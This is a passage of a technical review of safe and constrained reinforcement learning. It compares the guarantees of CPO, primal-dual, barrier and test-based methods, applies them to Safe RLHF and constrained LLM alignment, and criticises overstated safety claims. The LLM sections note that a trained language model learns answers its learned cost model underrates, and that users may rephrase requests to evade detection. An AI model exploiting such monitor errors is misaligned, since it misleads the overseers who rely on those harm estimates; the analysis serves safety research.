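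The result covers one frozen policy in the test environment. If the policy takes route A with probability 0.2, it fails in 2% of trips, but it would fail in 4% if bad weather doubled the route's failure rate. A simulated test doesn't account for errors in the simulator, and further training produces an untested policy.

A passed test also doesn't measure safety during training, when the agent may have failed thousands of times. Certifying 1,000 successive policies this way would take 326 failure-free episodes for each, or 326,000 in total. Even that wouldn't make training safe, because an unsafe policy causes failures during its test.

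### Comparing the costs

The four kinds of guarantee differ most in which policies they cover and in what the designer must know before training.

| Approach | What must be known or assumed beforehand | Data | Reward given up | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | A strictly safe policy exists; the transfer error is small | About 1/ε⁴ trajectories | Up to the error bound, plus any added margin | Average over all iterates |
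| CRPO | A very wide network can represent the value functions | About 1/ε⁶ samples | Up to the error bound | Random draw from iterates that passed the check |
| Log barrier | A strictly safe starting policy; bounds on the policy's gradients | About 1/ε⁶ samples | About η per constraint, plus network error | Every iterate, with high probability |
| Calibrated model | Safe initial behaviour; a valid β | Enough to shrink the model's uncertainty | 0.7 on the two routes after 100 trips on A | Every iterate, with high probability |
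| Test on new episodes | A setting where test failures are acceptable | At least 99 episodes for a limit of 0.03 | 0.3 to 1.7 on the two routes | One frozen policy |

The rates with ε omit constants that can be very large, so they show how the number of samples grows as ε shrinks but not which method needs the fewest for a given robot. The sample count for CRPO comes from Ni and Kamgarpour, who also note that CRPO's analysis assumes a simulator that can start from any state. With such a simulator and a problem small enough to store in a table, the method of Bai and colleagues, which tightens the constraint, needs only about 1/ε² samples to reach zero expected violation.

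For a deep network of ordinary size, an engineer can readily meet the assumptions of only one of these guarantees, the test on new episodes. A robot that must also be safe while it learns needs a safe starting policy and either valid bounds on how its cost can change or a model with a known limit on its errors.

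## Do constrained methods for language models have the same gaps?

Researchers can test a robot's safety on new episodes by counting its collisions with a sensor. No sensor can detect a harmful answer from a language model, so researchers who train these models under a safety constraint use a second network to estimate how harmful each answer is. Both the constraint and many of the tests depend on that estimate.

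### How Safe RLHF trains a model

Developers commonly adapt language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Here the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the whole answer counts as one action. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added the constraint of a CMDP to this process, and they believe they were the first to do so.

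Their annotators rank the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also label each answer safe or harmful, using 14 categories such as violence and privacy violation. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R(y, x), where x is the prompt and y the answer, and the harmlessness data trains a cost model C(y, x). Both rely on the Bradley–Terry model of human choice. For costs, it sets the probability that people find answer y₁ more harmful than y₂ at

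σ(C(y₁, x) − C(y₂, x)), where σ is the sigmoid function

A term in the cost model's training loss uses the safety labels to push the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below zero.

Ideally, every answer the model might give would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited only the average cost over prompts and answers. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. PPO trains the language model to maximize reward minus λ times cost, with a penalty for diverging from its starting point, and the program adjusts λ during training.

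Safe RLHF started from Alpaca-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and collected new answers and human judgments in every round. From the second round on, it added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Annotators labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful. In evaluations by OpenAI's GPT-4, the adjustable multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. However, Safe RLHF, like Recovery RL, has no safety theorem.

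### Gaps shared with control tasks

One of CPO's gaps is smaller in Safe RLHF. CPO's surrogate is inaccurate because a new policy visits different states, but the prompts in Safe RLHF don't depend on the policy. The problem returns in longer conversations, where one answer affects the user's next message, and inside PPO, which treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action.

The penalty has the same weaknesses as in control tasks. Safe RLHF estimates the current cost from a moving average, which includes answers from earlier versions of the model, so λ responds late. Its update rule is also unusual:

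ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α · λ_k · (J_C(π_k) − d)

Adding up N updates gives

average of λ_k(J_C(π_k) − d) = ln(λ_N/λ_0)/(αN)

With the ordinary rule, a bounded multiplier λ limits the average violation. Here it limits only an average weighted by λ at the time of each violation, so violations at a low λ barely count. If α = 0.04, as in the last two rounds, and the cost stays 1 above the limit, λ needs about 25 updates to rise from 0.5 to 1, but about 200 to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. If λ has fallen during a long safe period, the model can exceed the limit for many updates before the penalty is strong enough to correct it.

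As in control tasks, the theory covers an average of the iterates, but engineers deploy the last one. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, raise this objection to safe RLHF methods that take a few gradient steps per multiplier update.

A limit on average cost can also hide more harm in a language model than in a robot. A count of collisions can't be negative, but the cost model can give very safe answers negative costs, which offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If 90 answers have a cost of −5 and ten harmful ones have a cost of 15, the average is −3, which still meets the stricter of the two limits.

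### A cost that nobody observes

Constrained methods for language models have a gap that the control tasks lack, because the cost of an answer is itself a prediction and the true cost is never observed. A robot's cost critic also predicts future costs, but the program can compare those predictions with the costs that follow.

On test data from the three rounds, Dai and colleagues' cost models correctly ranked 74% to 76% of answer pairs and correctly classified 85% to 96% of answers as safe or harmful. Human judgments are uncertain too, since the annotators agreed on safety only about two thirds of the time.

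The two-route example applies to a language model if route A is answering a risky type of question in full and route B is refusing. A cost model that detects only 80% of the harmful answers makes the same error as the critic, estimating route A's failure probability at 0.08 instead of 0.1. The constraint then allows full answers with probability 0.375, so the true probability of harm is 0.0375, above the limit of 0.03.

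With a robot, a long enough test would reveal the excess. But if an engineer uses the same cost model to score new answers, the measured rate is 0.375 × 0.08 = 0.03, exactly the limit, and scoring more answers won't change it. New human labels can reveal the error, though annotators also miss some harmful answers. If they miss half, a test of 100 answers with no harmful labels rules out only true rates above about 6%.

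Training tends to make the error worse, because the language model learns to give answers whose cost the cost model underestimates. Researchers found the same selection effect in cost critics. Dai and colleagues limit it by training a new cost model in each round on answers from the latest language model. In the second round, when they added the provocative prompts, the cost model's classification accuracy fell from 95.62% to 84.54%, perhaps because the new cases were harder to judge.

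### Bounding the parametrization gap

The penalty for diverging from the starting model makes the Lagrangian easier to work with. If a model could produce any distribution of answers, the best one for a given λ would be proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(y, x) − λC(y, x))/β)

where π_ref is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. Each λ has exactly one best policy, as with an entropy bonus. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this property to find the best multiplier first and then train the language model only once.

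A real network can't produce every distribution. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds the resulting error. It assumes that for any policy, some setting of the network's weights gives answer probabilities that differ from the policy's by a total of at most ν for each prompt, with a similar condition on the KL divergence from the starting model. This resembles the ε-universal families of Paternain and colleagues. The paper also assumes that scores are bounded, that the network can satisfy the constraints by a margin, and that the dual function is curved enough near its minimum.

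The first result is that the dual value differs from the best constrained value by an amount proportional to ν. The second concerns the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at the best multiplier. Its average safety score differs from the ideal policy's by at most an amount proportional to √ν, so halving this bound requires a network four times as accurate.

For the one-shot method with one constraint, the bound on the difference in safety is

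√(2L(M + β + Mλ)ν)

Here M is the largest score in absolute value, and L is the largest curvature of the dual function, which equals the variance of the safety scores divided by β. Suppose M = 20, λ = 1, ν = 0.01 and the safety scores have a standard deviation of 5. With β = 0.1, as in Safe RLHF, L is 250 and the bound is about 14, which is larger than the safety improvements of 3 to 9 that the experiments required. Zhang and colleagues consider a small ν reasonable because large networks can approximate any function and aligned models stay close to their starting point, but this argument doesn't give a value for ν.

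The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible weights for each multiplier. A further analysis allows for inexact training, but its guarantee applies to the best iterate, which may not be the last.

Their own method alternates between training the language model and updating the multiplier. They tested it on Alpaca-7B with reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a reinforcement learning loop. The method came close to all seven required safety improvements, while the one-shot method fell short of the lower ones and overshot the higher ones. A second test, on LLaMA2-7B, required improvements in both harmlessness and humour. The model generally met both requirements, but as they rose from 0.2 to 1.0 each, its gain in helpfulness fell from 1.11 to −0.02.

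In the Alpaca test, the same cost model guided training and produced the safety scores. The results therefore show that the method controls the estimated cost, which is the only cost in the theorem. A separate GPT-based evaluation provides a check independent of this cost model.

Other proofs don't cover the neural networks used in practice. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) bounds both the lost reward and the constraint violation, but leaves parametrized policies, such as neural networks, to future work because the problem may no longer be convex.

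### A safety test before release

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply a Seldonian test to the finished model. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate under a deliberately strict constraint that requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to be at most τ. The candidate passes the test if an upper confidence bound on its average cost, calculated from its answers to held-out prompts, is at most τ.

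According to their theorem, the probability that the program returns a model with an average cost above τ is at most δ. The proof assumes that the test scores are independent and that their average follows a normal distribution. The normal assumption is more plausible here than for rare failures, because the scores vary continuously and the test can use thousands of prompts. Hoeffding's inequality could replace it if the scores were bounded. The guarantee also requires users to send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold when users rephrase requests to avoid detection.

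As with other tests of a finished policy, approximations in training can't void the theorem. However, the average cost in the theorem comes from the cost model's output, and this cost model is harder to interpret than the one in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues train it only on comparisons, without the safe and harmful labels, so a limit of zero has no fixed connection to harm. The training loss depends only on the differences in cost between answers, so adding 5 to every cost wouldn't change the loss, but it could make a model that passed at τ = 0 fail.

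The experiment to check the theorem consisted of 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and δ = 0.1, which allows a 10% failure rate. No trial returned a model that was unsafe according to the cost model. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just within the limit. But the trials used resampled data, so they may not have been fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

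In a single run per threshold with LLaMA3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds τ between 0 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46, more harmful on 29, and tied on 25. This comparison doesn't depend on the cost model, but with 100 prompts the difference is only borderline significant.

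### Work from 2026

The newest papers each address a different gap. Li and colleagues make the last iterate converge by using optimistic updates, as Ding and colleagues did for CMDPs.

If the model can produce any distribution of answers, the last iterate provably converges to the optimum. For a real network, the proof guarantees only that it gets near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The proof assumes bounded scores, a strictly safe policy, and a starting model that gives every possible answer a probability of at least p_min. Any standard language model gives every answer some probability, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, p_min can't exceed about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. The scores again come from learned models.

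*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the constraint when the model generates answers, which avoids the question of which training iterate to deploy. The method only has to find the multiplier λ. The slope of the dual function is exactly the harm budget minus the expected cost, so a simple search can find λ if the program can estimate that cost. But the exact formula reweights every possible answer, so a program has to approximate it, and the method still relies on a cost model.

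*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses no cost model. Evaluators judge whether each conversation is harmless, and the program converts the share of positive judgments into an estimate of how far the conversation is from the safety limit. With the sigmoid function, for example, 60% positive judgments imply a margin of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The proof guarantees convergence to the best constrained policy at a known rate, but it assumes that the function linking harm to human judgments is known. If evaluators are more lenient than that function implies, the estimated margin is too large, and asking more evaluators doesn't correct it. The proof also assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for every possible combination of conversation and reply, which no practical language model has.

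*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* combines such judgments with a log barrier to keep every policy safe during training. The algorithm compares answers from the current model and copies with slightly altered weights, using the same random seed so that most of the difference comes from the weights. It estimates the remaining safety margin cautiously and shortens each step to fit that estimate, to allow for noisy judgments. In a small synthetic problem and a language-model task, the algorithm stayed within the limits throughout training. A primal-dual method crossed them repeatedly but came closer to the best reward.

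The guarantee needs a starting model that is known to be safe, the correct link between harm and judgments, and a very large number of human judgments. For a policy with n weights and a target accuracy of ε, the number of judgments grows roughly as 1/ε⁸ + n⁵/ε⁷. If the unstated constants are 1, a policy with only 100 weights would need about 10¹⁷ judgments to reach ε = 0.1.

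## What level of assurance does the word "safe" stand for?

Some researchers call a method safe because they have proved that its agent can never collide, and others because their agent collided less often than another one in a simulator. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, put such claims on a three-level scale, which Kushwaha and Biron praised in their 2026 review. The scale leaves out several things an engineer needs to know, including whether a theorem covers the program that actually runs.

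### Three levels of safety

The scale concerns constraints of the form c_k ≤ 0, where k is the time step. For a cart that brakes in front of a wall, c_k could be the distance it needs to stop minus the distance it has left. From strongest to weakest, the levels are:

- Level III, constraint satisfaction guaranteed: c_k ≤ 0 at every time step.
- Level II, constraint satisfaction with probability p: at every time step, the probability that c_k ≤ 0 is at least p.
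- Level I, constraint satisfaction encouraged: the designer penalizes violations, or limits only the expected total cost, so that E[Σ c_k] ≤ d.

The last inequality is the constraint of a CMDP. Every theorem about expected cost therefore belongs to Level I, even when all its premises hold. Safe policy iteration, the exact Lyapunov method that keeps every policy within the limit, is at the same level as a hand-set penalty.

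The levels aren't strictly ordered either. On the two routes, the cost return equals the probability of failure, so the limit of 0.03 is a Level I constraint when written as an expectation and a Level II constraint with p = 0.97 when written as a probability.

In a longer episode, Level II can even be the weaker of the two, because it treats each time step separately. Suppose p = 0.999 and an episode has 1,000 steps. Level II would allow all the violations to fall in one episode out of 1,000, but it would also allow every episode to contain exactly one violation. A limit of 0.03 on the expected number of violations per episode would rule out the second case, since at most 3% of episodes could then contain any violation.

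### Average cost or the cost of each episode

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint. It mainly distinguishes constraints on an average from those that must hold with probability 1.

If the usual benchmark limit of 25 applies to the mean, some episodes may cost far more. If it applies to every episode, none may. To enforce the stricter version, the program keeps track of the remaining budget η, which starts at the limit. After each step it sets

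η ← (η − c)/γ

and the agent may never take a step that costs more than η. Without discounting, an agent that has already spent 24 can spend only 1 more.

Wachi and colleagues note that the stricter constraints usually lower the reward. On the two routes, a single failure has a cost of 1, so an agent that must keep the cost of every episode below 1 can never take route A, and its reward is 4 instead of 5.8.

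Their results about how the formulations relate assume that costs are never negative. The cost model in Safe RLHF breaks this assumption, because it can give safe answers negative costs.

### During training or only afterwards

The three levels also don't specify when the constraint must hold. Wachi and colleagues record this separately in their survey, marking methods as safe during training, after convergence or both. They give neither mark to CPO, conservative safety critics, Recovery RL or the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO.

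Several methods that learn only from stored data are marked safe during training simply because the agent never acts during that time, so the mark does not indicate how the trained policy will behave. NPG-PD and CRPO, which have convergence proofs, are marked safe after convergence, but neither proof covers the last iterate, which is the policy that engineers normally deploy.

The survey's table also lists public code for many of the methods but doesn't show whether each method's theorem covers its code. For CRPO, it lists the version in the OmniSafe library next to the mark for safety, but CRPO's theorem for neural networks requires a network far wider than anyone would train. A reader who picks a method from the table could easily assume that the guarantee applies to the code.

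### What "provably safe" requires

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the field into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. It reserves the term "provably safe" for hard guarantees that hold during both training and operation.

Such a guarantee depends on a function that checks each action before the agent takes it. The function may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. To build it, the programmer usually calculates a set that contains every state the action could lead to and checks that the agent could stay safe after reaching any of them. If the agent starts in a state that passes this check, it can remain safe until the end of the episode. A conservative safety critic has a similar purpose, but it can accept unsafe actions as well as reject safe ones.

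The calculation requires a model that covers everything the real system might do. The model can be simpler than the system, as long as it overestimates the uncertainty. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe methods don't apply where no such model exists. When they tested these methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all of them were safe.

Even this strongest use of the word can have an exception. Engineers often settle for "legal safety", which leaves out violations that other people cause and the agent can't prevent. A self-driving car may therefore count as safe even if another driver hits it. Legal safety is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't measure a passenger's chance of being in a crash.

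Approximations can also undermine proofs at the higher levels, not only those for CMDPs. Brunke and colleagues describe controllers that learn a robot's dynamics with Gaussian processes and plan several steps ahead. To run in real time, these controllers approximate how uncertainty grows along the plan, which can lead to violations of a Level II constraint. An error in a learned barrier condition can also make a controller certify an unsafe action as safe. Methods with a reliable bound on their model error can account for such differences between the theorem and the code.

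### When surveys rate the same method differently

The three surveys each rate Recovery RL differently. Brunke and colleagues write that its critic "can only grant" Level I, because it is a function learned without a model. Krasowski and colleagues place Recovery RL among methods with probabilistic guarantees, and Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for it.

The ratings differ partly because the surveys use different criteria. Recovery RL belongs in the probabilistic group if a method only has to estimate the probability that an action is safe, but not if that estimate must be proved correct, because the Recovery RL paper leaves formal guarantees to future work.

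Ratings vary even more for the safety layer that Gal Dalal and others published in 2018, which replaces a proposed action with the closest one that satisfies a learned linear approximation of each constraint. Brunke and colleagues discuss it among methods that only encourage safety, and Krasowski and colleagues again choose the probabilistic group. Wachi and colleagues rate it safe during and after training, under a constraint that must hold with probability 1. That rating can be correct only if the linear approximation is accurate enough in every state the agent visits.

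In the 2026 review, Kushwaha and Biron instead classify methods by the type of certificate and its role in the algorithm. A Lyapunov function may shape the reward, add a term to the critic's training loss, filter actions or be the object of a formal verification. Methods described as "Lyapunov-based" can therefore provide very different degrees of assurance, since a reward term only discourages certain behaviour, while a verified condition rules it out.

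### The five families of methods compared

The deep versions of all five families reach Level I on Brunke and colleagues' scale. They differ in what their developers claimed and proved, and in what has to keep running for the results to apply.

| Method | Main claim | Theorem | Limits the researchers acknowledge | What the deep version supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration | Each exact update exceeds the limit by at most a stated amount | Approximation and sampling errors can produce a policy above the limit | Level I during training, with no proven cap on the excess |
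| Lyapunov-based methods | Every policy update nearly satisfies the constraints (2019 version) | Exact policy iteration keeps every policy within the limit | The claim ignores function approximation errors | Level I during training, if the first policy is safe |
| Conservative safety critics | A provable upper bound on the probability of failure at every iteration | A bound that depends on how much the critic overestimates danger | The guarantee fails early in training, and some failures are unavoidable | Level I during training, while the filter is running |
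| Recovery RL | More successes for each violation | None | Formal guarantees remain future work | Level I during training, while the recovery policy is running |
| Primal-dual methods | No duality gap, and convergence to the best constrained policy | The average over all iterates approaches the limit | Common networks may not satisfy the premises, and averages can hide oscillation | Level I after training, with no proven limit for the last policy |

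A test on new episodes can raise a single frozen policy to Level II, whichever method produced it. If the policy completes 100 episodes without a failure, the test bounds its failure probability per episode at 0.0295 with 95% confidence, which means that such tests give a valid bound 95% of the time. The probability p in the definition of Level II covers only the agent's behaviour, so a paper that reports a single "probability of safety" should specify whether it means p or the confidence level.

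### How later papers restate the guarantees

Achiam and colleagues vary their claim about constraint satisfaction within the paper that introduced CPO. In the abstract they promise near-constraint satisfaction, but in the introduction they propose "the first such algorithm" to guarantee that every policy during learning satisfies the constraints. In the closing discussion they say that CPO trains networks while "approximately satisfying constraints", which is the only one of the three claims that describes what the program did in the experiments.

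Later papers have repeated the stronger versions. In *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)*, Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues (2024) use CPO to train a controller that helps detect faults in industrial equipment. They write that CPO has theoretical guarantees of near-constraint satisfaction "throughout all training", and in the same sentence they mention CPO's success with neural network policies. A reader could reasonably conclude that the guarantee covers those networks. The paper later explains that the optimization program linearizes the constraint and that the resulting policies may violate the constraint because of the approximations.

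In the same paper, Zaccaria and colleagues also credit CPO with a guarantee that reward never falls, as Brunke and colleagues had done in 2021. Achiam's group proved this for a different algorithm, the penalized update. For CPO itself, they proved only a limit on how far reward can fall.

The fault-detection study also shows how a Level I constraint can turn into a Level III claim. Its cost is 1 whenever the system's output strays too far from a target, and d limits how much of this the controller may allow. Zaccaria and colleagues add that with d = 0, the output must stay within its bounds at all times. This follows mathematically, because a non-negative cost can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. But their model of the equipment includes Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so some violation is always possible and no controller can meet a limit of exactly zero. CPO's theorem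 would also allow a cost above d.

Conservative safety critics have also been described in stronger terms than their original paper uses. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that without assumptions about the problem they cannot guarantee the absence of failures and "can at best reduce" their probability. Brunke and colleagues summarize the method as ensuring "provably safe policy improvement at each iteration", but they assign it to Level I. A reader who sees only the summary would think the method offers much more assurance than that rating indicates.

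In a preprint dated September 2026, Tangri and Calliess write that Canary, their name for Cantelli CPO, inherits CPO's "rigorous trust-region guarantees". They also state that the bounds leave out estimation errors, and that none of the method's three kinds of update is certain to meet the constraint on the probability of high costs. These statements are consistent if "guarantee" means a limit on the size of a violation when calculations are exact, but in everyday English a guarantee of safety means that violations don't happen.

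These papers all disclose their approximations, but the guarantee is usually in the abstract or the first description of the method, while the caveat is in the section on implementation. Later papers are therefore more likely to repeat the guarantee than the caveat.

### The case for and against the label

One defence of the label is that "safe" describes the problem researchers are working on. Kushwaha and Biron define safe reinforcement learning as a class of constrained problems in which violations lead to partial or complete system failure. Krasowski and colleagues use the term for any method in which the agent considers safety as well as performance. By either definition, Recovery RL can carry the subtitle *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Recovery Zones* without a proof of safety.

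The other defence is that a theorem can be useful even if the program doesn't satisfy it. Achiam and colleagues point out that the trust region in earlier methods was a heuristic choice, and that their bound gives a reason for it. They describe CPO as approximating the guaranteed algorithm "in a principled way". From the theory they learned which quantity to constrain and why the steps should be small, and in their tests the program kept costs close to the limit.

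Methods with soft constraints need no model of the robot or its surroundings, so they also work where methods with stronger guarantees can't. Krasowski and colleagues call this the main advantage of such methods and see high potential for them where an unsafe action does little damage. If only methods with hard guarantees could be called "safe", the term would exclude most robots whose dynamics nobody can model reliably.

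The main argument on the other side comes from the same survey, whose abstract states that most safe reinforcement learning approaches "do not guarantee safety", although the name suggests that they do. Brunke and colleagues describe the Level I methods as "encouraging" safety. They add that much of the work on constrained reinforcement learning is still confined to "rather naive simulated tasks", so many methods have neither a proof nor much evidence from real machines.

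The argument that theory leads to better algorithms has some support, but it isn't a reason to trust a particular policy. In the 2019 Safety Gym tests, CPO did worse than Lagrangian methods that had no comparable bound. Experiments must determine whether a principled approximation works, and a good result applies only to the trained policy in its test environment.

The defenders' case is convincing for the field's name, since "safe reinforcement learning" can refer to a problem as they intend, but it is much weaker when "safe" describes a result. Calling a policy safe is a claim about its behaviour, and without a stated level of assurance, period and set of conditions, the word could have any of the meanings in the three surveys.

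As a partial remedy, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced Safety Gym, recommended reporting the average cost over all of training as well as the final policy's cost. A full description of an agent on the two routes could read: "The frozen policy failed in 20 of 1,000 new simulated episodes, so its failure probability in that simulator is below 0.03 with 95% confidence. During training, the agent failed in 6% of episodes, and no theorem limited that rate."
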